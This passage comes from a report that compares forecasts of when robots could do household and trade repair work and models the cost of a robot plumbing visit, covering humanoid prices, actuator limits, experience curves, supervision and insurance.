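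How wrong the forecast was depends on the standard. If fairly reliable folding in a laboratory is enough, the forecast was perhaps a few years early, since Epoch AI rated laundry "validated in lab" in February 2026. Robots still don't meet the survey's own standard. Figure's robot took more than a minute per towel in 2026, and a store employee would be much faster and more reliable.

Other forecasts from 2016 also moved later. Of the 18 tasks that researchers considered in both 2016 and 2023, 15 had later dates in the second survey.

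In mathematics, by contrast, the forecast dates were too late. The 2023 respondents thought AI would need 22 years to routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026, as Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff recount in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved with AI the following month. The theorem forecast was off by nearly two decades, so it hardly matters whether AI also chose which theorems to prove, as the survey required.

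A more recent panel also expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened in the first year. Assuming the same chance every year, the median forecast implied only about a 6% chance of that.

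The 2023 respondents expected a robot to wire a house before AI could do either of these mathematical tasks. They got the order wrong, presumably because they underestimated how much it helps that mathematical work can be checked quickly and without causing harm.

AI reached publishable mathematics in about a seventh of the predicted time. If wiring had also taken a seventh of its predicted time, it would have become feasible for robots in early 2026, and there is no sign that it did. Laundry has already taken almost twice as long as predicted. With the same delay, wiring would become feasible in the mid-2050s.

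Each ratio comes from one kind of task, so neither is a forecast. Wiring a house takes some planning, which AI may already do well, but it is mostly drilling, pulling, stripping and fastening, so the laundry error is more relevant. However, robots have improved quickly since 2023, and a new survey would probably give an earlier date than the old one. I would treat 2040 as the middle of a range from the early 2030s to at least the mid-2050s.

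### Every task and every occupation

The same survey produced two dates for AI in general that would seem to cover plumbing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do the same for every occupation by 2116. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption, so both are closest to competitive service.

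An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a gap of almost 70 years makes little sense. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. One explanation they suggest is that respondents thought of physical work when considering occupations but not when considering tasks. If so, the 2047 date may not cover plumbing, even though the definition includes it.

Respondents also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by science, health care, management and the arts. The building trades were not among the top five groups. Many of these AI researchers apparently expected work like their own to be automated later than an electrician's. That order looks less likely after the past year.

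### Dishwashers by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, has more recently asked panelists about robots, as part of a comparison of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critical forum post from November 2025, quotes in full the scenario with the slowest progress. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, but they are slower than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance.

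In the moderate scenario of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), robots do the dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, robots can assist in any home or factory in the world, and AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if the AI is as reliable as a human professional and its computing costs no more than that person's salary. This comparison excludes the price of the robot's body.

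None of the scenarios mentions repairs, but the rapid one would probably include the ability to do many of them. The average expert predicted that in 2030, 23% of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the best match and 28% would pick the slow one, which leaves about half for the moderate one. The institute at first reported these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios.

A panelist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would call the progress rapid would answer 23%. That same panelist would see almost no chance of progress that most people would call rapid. The institute changed its wording in December 2025 after critics pointed this out. Another objection in the forum post is that panelists could not choose anything slower than the slow scenario, which may have nudged them toward predicting faster progress. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow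 scenario had already happened.

Robots look close to the slow scenario after Figure's dishwasher demonstration, though nobody has shown that a robot can do this chore as reliably as a person.

Karger and colleagues asked a separate group of economists for probabilities, and on average they put the probability of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%. Even if the rapid scenario came true by 2030, they expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% today. The experts in the study attributed only about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

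These economists therefore expect a long gap between robots that can work in any home and the replacement of most human work. This isn't a forecast about the trades, since plumbers could lose most of their hours while other jobs grew. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expect it at different times. People who agree on when plumbing robots will be competitive could likewise disagree by decades about when the fourth threshold will be reached.

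### Forecasting sites

Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can submit. In October 2025, its forecasters expected "a reliable and general household robot" in August 2032, with a 50% chance that the date would fall between April 2029 and June 2038. A month later, the median date was April 2032, according to a list of related forecasts on Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022). Only 53 people had taken part.

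Manifold, a play-money betting site, has a market called *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, on whether such a robot will exist before 2030. The robot must be highly reliable at household chores as varied as those in American homes. It can be anywhere in the world, but someone must have credibly documented it in public. Traders put the chance at 67% in January 2025 and 49% that December. Part of the fall may be because the deadline was about a year closer.

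Interpolating between the points on Metaculus's November forecast gives roughly a 32% chance before 2030, well below Manifold's 49% a month later. Both forecasts are about chores and were made before Figure's test in 30 homes.

Another Metaculus question is a better guide to repair work. Forecasters estimate when the public will be able to buy a robot that can reliably and safely change a baby's diaper without help. In November 2025 the middle date was July 2041, about nine years after the date for the household robot, and the range ran from 2033 to 2061. Like a plumbing robot, this machine would have to use the right amount of force on something it must not damage, in a stranger's home, with no second chance after a serious mistake. The nine-year gap suggests how much time forecasters add for making a capable robot safe and turning it into a product.

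Some of the site's other numbers look too optimistic. On Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters expected companies to sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Shipment forecasts from Counterpoint and IDC imply only about 1.5 million for all uses from 2026 through 2030. Forecasters were more cautious about Tesla. In October 2025, they expected its robots to go on sale to American consumers in May 2029, well after Musk's current date for the first deliveries to companies.

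### Levine, Brooks and Holson

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is among the more optimistic researchers. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a median estimate of about five years for robots that could run a household on their own. That would be about 2030, two years before the Metaculus date. Like the executives who give early dates, he has inside knowledge and a company to promote.

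Brooks has made dated predictions since January 2018 and grades them every New Year's Day. He usually gives the earliest year he thinks something could happen. In 2018 he wrote that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030, and he hoped they would be by 2040. He also predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He thought such a robot would be sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

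The laboratory date has held up well. Figure's robots worked in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026, though the chores didn't involve stairs. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks added that robots in use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. If he is right, the first competitive repair robots will arrive after 2036 or rely on special tools instead of humanlike hands.

Holson's forecast for home robots, revised from at least 15 years to at least six, also gives only an earliest date, 2032. Holson might think the most likely date is several years later, so Holson and Levine may disagree by more than the two years between their dates.

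### General AI and full automation

Many well-known AI forecasts leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) among experts who assumed it would arrive this century, but its definition of AGI covers only non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations.

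Metaculus has a question about AGI that includes a test of robotics. According to Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, the system must be able to assemble a model car from instructions. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast on this question moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Building a model from a kit is a little like installing wiring from a plan, but the parts are all new and easy to reach, which is often not true in repair work.

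In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious, giving a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month.

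Taken literally, full automation includes plumbing, so Erdil's date would be the earliest here for replacing most hours of work. Patel's date is harder to apply because expert AI would bring trade robots much closer only if it also sped up the physical side of robotics.

### Jobs and hours

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes an implicit forecast about robots when it projects employment. In 2025 it projected that the number of electricians would grow by 9% between 2024 and 2034, and the number of plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters by 4%. With that many electricians, robots could do more than half of electrical work in 2034 only if the total amount of work more than doubled, so the bureau evidently doesn't expect the fourth threshold to be reached by then.

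The bureau's projections are compatible with the other three. If electrical work grew by 15% and human jobs by 9%, robots could be doing about 5% of the work, which would be enough for a sizable supervised service. The bureau also relies heavily on past trends, so its projections probably wouldn't reflect a sudden change in what robots can do.

Forecasts of the share of work hours that robots will take over are rare, even for chores. Verdict describes a 2023 study in which 65 AI experts from Britain and Japan expected robots to be doing 39% of household chores by 2033. That is less than half of the work, and chores are easier than repairs.

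### The dates side by side

| Forecast | Made | Date | Closest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine: robots run a household alone | September 2025 | About 2030 | None; chores only |
| Metaculus: reliable, general household robot | November 2025 | April 2032 | None; chores only |
| Holson: home robots | 2026 | 2032 at the earliest | None; chores only |
| AI researchers: wiring a new home is feasible | October 2023 | About 2040 | Demonstration, in new construction |
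| McKinsey: humanoids pull wires and install pipes under supervision | 2025 | Mid-2030s or later | Supervised service, in new construction |
| Brooks: hands of robots in use still far below human ones | January 2026 | Beyond 2036 | Competitive service unlikely before then |
| Metaculus: diaper-changing robot on sale | November 2025 | July 2041 | Competitive service, but in child care |
| AI researchers: machines better and cheaper at every task | October 2023 | 2047 | Competitive service |
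| AI researchers: machines better and cheaper in every occupation | October 2023 | 2116 | Competitive service |
| Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field | November 2026 | 2030 | Unclear for physical work |
| Erdil: full automation | November 2026 | 2040 | Replacement of most hours, if it includes physical work |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics: more electricians and plumbers | 2025 | Not by 2034 | Replacement of most hours |

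The forecasts for chores fall between 2030 and the early 2030s, although Holson's is a minimum. Several forecasts for harder physical work fall around 2040. That is also roughly when repair robots would come into wide use if one were demonstrated in a trade in 2028 and adoption then took the median time it took for earlier robots. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters were answering different questions and many of them know the same history of slow progress in robotics.

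AI researchers in 2023 predicted that it would not be feasible for robots to wire a new house until about 2040, but McKinsey thinks supervised humanoids might be pulling wires on building sites by the mid-2030s. Both could be right, since a supervised robot can leave the difficult connections to a person. But the 2023 forecast predates most of the progress in robot learning, so its date is more likely than McKinsey's to be too late.

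None of these forecasts gives a date for robots doing service work in existing homes. It would be useful to ask forecasters when a company's robots will first complete 1,000 plumbing repairs in occupied American homes within a year. No person could touch or remotely control the robots, and at least 95% of the jobs would have to need no return visit. Forecasters could give the dates by which they think this is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened, and anyone could later check their answers.

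## Robot prices and the cost of a repair visit

To reach the third threshold, competitive service, a robot has to fix a leaking valve for about what a plumber would charge. Some humanoids already cost less than a plumber's van, so the price of the machine probably won't be the main obstacle. Mistakes, supervision and travel are likely to cost a repair company more.

### What robots cost in late 2026

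The cheapest humanoids come from Unitree. A version of its R1 with two arms on a fixed or wheeled base starts at $3,930, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026). In June Unitree cut the starting price of the walking R1 from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 (about $4,350), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). The G1, a larger model that many laboratories use, started at 85,000 yuan (about $12,400) in March, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. Rivière and Denain put its price at $13,500 in February.

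Customers often pay much more than the starting price. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a price of $27,300 before tax for the G1, presumably for a better-equipped version. That price had fallen from more than $50,000 over 12 to 18 months.

1X charges $20,000 for its Neo home robot. Customers can also rent one for $499 a month, according to 1X's *NEO Home Robot Order Today*, with a six-month minimum (Merritt 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is taking deposits on a home robot that it expects to sell for $20,000 in 2028 or later. The same report gives a list price of $29,900 for Unitree's full-size H2.

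UBTech's Walker S3, a factory robot, starts at 180,000 yuan (about $26,000), roughly half the price of the previous model, according to 中财网's *优必选Walker S3降价至18万 机器人量产拐点加速* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. In TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026), another Chinese maker says about $14,600 is now enough for a humanoid that can do practical tasks.

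American humanoids can cost far more. Rivière and Denain put the Figure 03 at $130,000, about ten times the price they give for a G1. Some expensive humanoids aren't built for physical work. CNA's *US$89,000 humanoid AI robot hits the streets of New York* (2026) describes one that talks, helps children with homework and folds itself into a travel case.

None of the robots available at these prices can replace a shut-off valve. The prices cover only the hardware, and a repair robot may need stronger hardware.

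### Motors, hands and batteries

Knuhtsen and colleagues studied the G1's design, talked to suppliers, and estimated that its parts cost $8,976. They attribute 50% to 70% of a humanoid's parts cost to its actuators, the motor and gearbox units that move the joints. Many robot makers pair a small motor with a gearbox that multiplies its turning force 30 to 200 times. One common type takes about 13 steps to make, including hours of heat treatment. Unitree uses a stronger motor and a much simpler gearbox, which can make an actuator up to 80% cheaper.

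This design has a drawback for repair work. With less help from the gears, the motor needs more current, and the heat it gives off each second rises with the square of the current:

heat = I²R

where I is the current and R is the resistance of the motor's windings. Early G1s could hold two or three kilograms with bent arms for only two or three minutes, and then needed about half an hour to cool. Newer ones can carry five kilograms that way for 10 to 15 minutes, but can hold the same weight at arm's length for only about a minute.

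Loosening a stubborn nut with 40 newton-meters of torque takes a pull of 160 newtons on a 25-centimeter wrench, about the weight of 16 kilograms. That is a little over three times the five-kilogram load, so if current rises in proportion to force, the motors would heat up about ten times as fast and reach their limit in about six seconds. One pull takes less time than that, but a seized nut may need many, and the motors may not be able to pull that hard. A robot with stronger arms would probably cost more than a G1.

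Hands also add to the price. In early 2025 a G1 cost $16,000 with three-fingered hands and $21,000 with five-fingered ones, according to *Humanoid Robot Price Break*. A dexterous hand needs many strong actuators small enough to fit in a finger or forearm. Instrumental's company blog post *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* calls these actuators the main obstacle to better hands.

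Some makers keep a robot's fingers slim by moving them with tendons, cables that run to motors farther up the arm. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that Neo's tendon-driven hands can also sense touch, control their force and resist water, all of which would help under a sink. But tendons can stretch and fray, and soft fingertips wear down against grit and sharp brass. Musk has described the same problem with Optimus.

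A repair company might avoid much of this expense by using simpler hands. Velagapudi, of Agility Robotics, told Instrumental that customers care more about durability and how much a robot can lift than about humanlike fingers. Technicians can fit Agility's Digit with different tools, but it can't yet change them itself. A plumbing robot would have to change its own tools, because the valve job needs wrenches, pliers and a saw. The arms are getting cheap. TechNode's *Unitree launches a seven-axis dexterous arm starting at RMB9,900* (2026) puts the price of a single arm at about $1,450, with a claimed repeat accuracy of about 0.1 millimeters.

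The cheapest robots also have shorter battery life and less computing power. The two-armed R1 runs for about an hour and a half on its battery, compared with four hours for Neo and eight for the Walker S3. A robot could plug itself in at the customer's house, though not always on an electrical job, where the power may be off. The basic R1 can do 10 trillion computing operations a second and the Walker S3 about 2,070 trillion. A robot with the less powerful computer would probably have to run a large VLA over the internet, which could be a problem in a basement with a weak signal.

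### How costs fall as output grows

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. The experience curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in unit cost each time total output, counted from the first unit ever made, doubles:

C = C₀(1 − r)ᵈ

Here C₀ is today's cost, r is the fall per doubling, and d is the number of doublings. If r is 20%, a robot that costs $20,000 today will cost $16,000 after one doubling, $12,800 after two and $10,240 after three. Each doubling takes twice as many robots as the last, so costs fall quickly in a young industry and more slowly later.

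Unitree's sales give a rough idea of r for humanoids. Gasgoo reports that the company sold five in 2023 and 410 in 2024, when the average price was 260,700 yuan. In the first nine months of 2025 it sold about 3,550 at an average of about 168,000 yuan. Cumulative sales therefore doubled a little more than three times while the average price fell by 36%, or about 13% per doubling. The average cost of making a robot fell more slowly, from about 82,000 yuan to 62,000, or about 8% per doubling.

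Even the 8% is uncertain. Unitree was selling more small models, which lowers the average cost without any learning. But its humanoids also share parts with its four-legged robots. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that the company sold 33,294 four-legged robots and only 5,632 humanoids between 2023 and 2025. Its engineers had therefore learned much of what they needed before the first humanoid sale, so counting only humanoids overstates how many doublings it took to bring the cost down.

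For the industry as a whole, HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint count of more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. With the machines from earlier years, the total is probably about 60,000. If it reaches 1.5 million by the end of 2030, as the shipment forecasts imply, output will double about 4.6 more times:

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost in 2030 of a robot that costs $20,000 now |
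|---|---|
| 8%, like Unitree's production costs | $13,600 |
| 13%, like Unitree's prices | $10,500 |
| 20% | $7,100 |

American repair companies may not get these prices if the US restrictions on new foreign-made robots stay in place. If a repair robot needs stronger arms and tougher hands than today's humanoids have, manufacturers would start with little experience making those parts. The parts would cost more at first, but their cost could also fall faster.

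### What banks and consultants expect

Investment banks' forecasts from 2025 look high for the cheapest robots. Morgan Stanley expected the price of a humanoid in rich countries to fall from about $200,000 in 2024 to about $50,000 by 2050, with much lower prices for buyers who could use Chinese suppliers. Bank of America estimated that the parts for a humanoid, mostly Chinese-made, would cost about $35,000 at the end of 2025 and $13,000 to $17,000 in the early 2030s. The parts in Unitree's G1 humanoid already cost less than $9,000. The banks were probably thinking of larger and more capable machines, so their forecasts may be reasonable for a robot that can do a plumber's work.

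Banks earn fees when robot companies sell shares, so they gain if investors expect a large market. They have less reason to overstate robot prices, since high prices make a large market less plausible.

Bain, a consulting firm, made a bolder forecast in 2025 that robots would be able to do a wide range of physical tasks within five years, at a cost that rivals or beats human labor. Its argument relies partly on robots working 24 hours a day, which suits factories much better than repair companies, because most repair customers are asleep at night. Bain's annual technology report (Bain, 2025) was more cautious. It said most humanoids still depended heavily on people, and it expected homes to take longer than factories and uses such as light construction to start emerging within a decade. Bain sells advice to companies that are deciding whether to buy robots, so it has an interest in their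 taking the subject seriously, although it also told most of them that it was too early to spend much.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think a humanoid can already compete with people at moving light bins in a warehouse. They calculated that a G1 doing this job costs less than $30 an hour, even if someone controls it remotely the whole time. They assumed two shifts a day, a two-year life and a service contract that costs 15% of the price, probably each year. The robot would need to cool down or charge for a third to a half of each shift, which leaves roughly 4,200 to 5,500 working hours over its life. At $27,300, the robot and its service contract would then cost between $6 and $9 an hour, which could leave most of the $30 to pay the operator.

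SemiAnalysis sells its research to subscribers, and the article is openly enthusiastic about Unitree, but its assumptions about the robot's lifespan and upkeep are fairly conservative. Its result shouldn't be applied to repairs, mainly because a warehouse robot can drop a plastic bin and try again at almost no cost.

In 2022, Elon Musk expected Tesla's Optimus robot to cost "much less than $20,000," according to IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected*. Unitree now sells humanoids for under $20,000, while Tesla has not yet delivered an Optimus to an outside customer.

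### Adding up one visit

The cost of sending a robot to a repair can be written as:

cost = h(P/L + m + sw) + T + (1 − q)F

The robot spends h hours on the job. P is its price, L is the number of hours it works before it wears out, and m is upkeep per hour. A supervisor who earns w an hour spends a share s of their time on this robot. T is the cost of travel, q is the share of jobs that succeed, and F is the cost of a failed visit, including sending a plumber to finish the work.

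In this example, a robot costs $20,000, the price of a Neo, and lasts 4,500 hours, near the low end of the warehouse range. It takes four hours to do a plumber's one-hour job, which is near the fast end of Rivière and Denain's range for today's robots. It finishes 92% of jobs, as in one of the earlier 40-action examples. A service contract at 15% of the price each year for two years adds about $1.33 per hour of operation.

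The median American plumber earned about $30 an hour in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. With benefits and other employment costs, $45 an hour is a reasonable guess, and one plumber might watch ten robots. The other inputs, $50 for travel and $400 for a failed visit, are assumptions.

| Part of the cost | Per visit |
|---|---|
| The robot's price, spread over its life | $18 |
| Upkeep | $5 |
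| Supervision | $18 |
| Travel | $50 |
| Failed visits | $32 |
| Total | $123 |

A plumber who does the same job in an hour, with the same travel cost and a 2% failure rate, would cost the company $103. In both cases the customer would pay more than the company's cost, because the call-out charge also covers the office, advertising and profit. A robot company would have most of those expenses too, so they make little difference to the comparison.

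Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change | Cost of the visit |
|---|---|
| Robot costs half as much | $114 |
| Robot works twice as fast | $103 |
| 99% of jobs succeed | $95 |
| Robot costs $130,000 | $221 |
| Robot lasts only 700 hours | $220 |
| Each robot has its own supervisor | $285 |

Halving the robot's price saves about $9 a visit, and even a free robot would save only $18. Raising the success rate from 92% to 99% saves $28. Price matters for an expensive machine like the Figure 03, but durability can matter just as much. A robot that wore out after about 700 hours, a month of nonstop work, would add almost as much to the bill as one that cost $130,000.

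Supervision is the largest risk to the budget. A remote plumber who watched one slow robot for the whole job would cost $180 in wages, four times the wages for doing the repair in person. Supervised service can therefore save money only if robots rarely need help, work much faster or have lower-paid operators. Reducing supervision isn't enough if the robot is unreliable. With a 92% success rate, a robot repair would cost $105 even without supervision, slightly more than the plumber's $103. With a 99% success rate, it would match the plumber's cost if one person could watch about seven robots.

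Setup could also be expensive. In *Humanoidization*, a podcast episode by Bartneck and Allan (2024), Bruce MacDonald, an engineering professor at the University of Auckland, said that installing and programming a robot can cost as much as buying it. A factory pays for setup once, but a repair robot works somewhere new on every visit. If someone had to spend even half an hour preparing each kitchen, that would add about $22 to the bill.

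### Damage, insurance and waiting

A single figure for the cost of a failed visit doesn't distinguish between a job the robot couldn't finish and a flooded kitchen. Suppose a flood costs $15,000 to repair. If robots cause a flood in one of every 1,000 visits, floods add $15 to the average cost of a visit. At one in every 100, they add $150, more than all the other costs combined. Fires could cost much more, though they should be rarer. If a fire costs $500,000 and robots cause one in every 100,000 electrical jobs, fires add $5 to the average cost of an electrical job.

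People cause floods and fires too, so a robot only has to do about as well as they do. But insurers have long records of plumbers' claims and none for robots. If a robot passed the 3,000-job flood test described earlier, an insurer would know only that its flood rate was probably below one in 1,000. The insurer would have reason to charge for a rate close to that, even if the robot were much safer. Early robot repairs may therefore carry high premiums that fall as the robots build up a record.

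Repair robots may also be idle much of the time, because repairs are scattered across a city and most customers want them at convenient times. The 4,500-hour figure is based on a robot that is busy for much of two shifts a day, which is possible in a warehouse. A robot that did one four-hour visit each working day and became obsolete after two years would work only about 2,100 hours, which would raise the robot's cost per visit from $18 to $38.

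The formula also omits the customer's time. If somebody has to stay home while the robot works, a job that takes it four hours instead of a plumber's one uses three more hours of their day. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, that adds $60 to the cost, enough to cancel out the savings from a cheaper and more reliable robot. The robot could work while everyone is out, but only if the customer trusts it not to flood the house.

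### Using a robot the customer already owns

A robot repair costs less if the household already has the robot for cleaning and laundry, because there is no travel cost and the owner has already paid for the machine. Upkeep, supervision and failures come to about $55, roughly half the $103 cost of sending a plumber. Even with a 92% success rate, a remote plumber could spend more than a third of the four hours helping the robot before the total reached $103.

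1X already offers Neo's owners remote help with chores. A plumbing company could offer help from licensed plumbers in the same way, but the owner would still need the right tools and parts, such as a new valve.

Few people would buy a robot for its repairs alone. Saving about $50 on each of five repairs a year would come to $250, or half a month of Neo's $499 rent. At four hours of work a day, Neo costs about $4 an hour, so a household that found it useful for chores could have it do repairs for almost nothing extra. How soon robot repairs become possible therefore depends partly on how many people buy robots for housework. The purchase price includes a three-year warranty, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, but an owner would want to check that it covered plumbing.

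The most serious limitation is lack of strength. Neo has a soft body and moves slowly, which suits a machine that works around children. A robot strong enough to loosen a corroded nut could also injure someone, so makers of home robots have a good reason to keep them weak. A weak robot could still press the reset button on a ground-fault outlet, or close a main water valve that turns easily if a pipe burst while the family was away.
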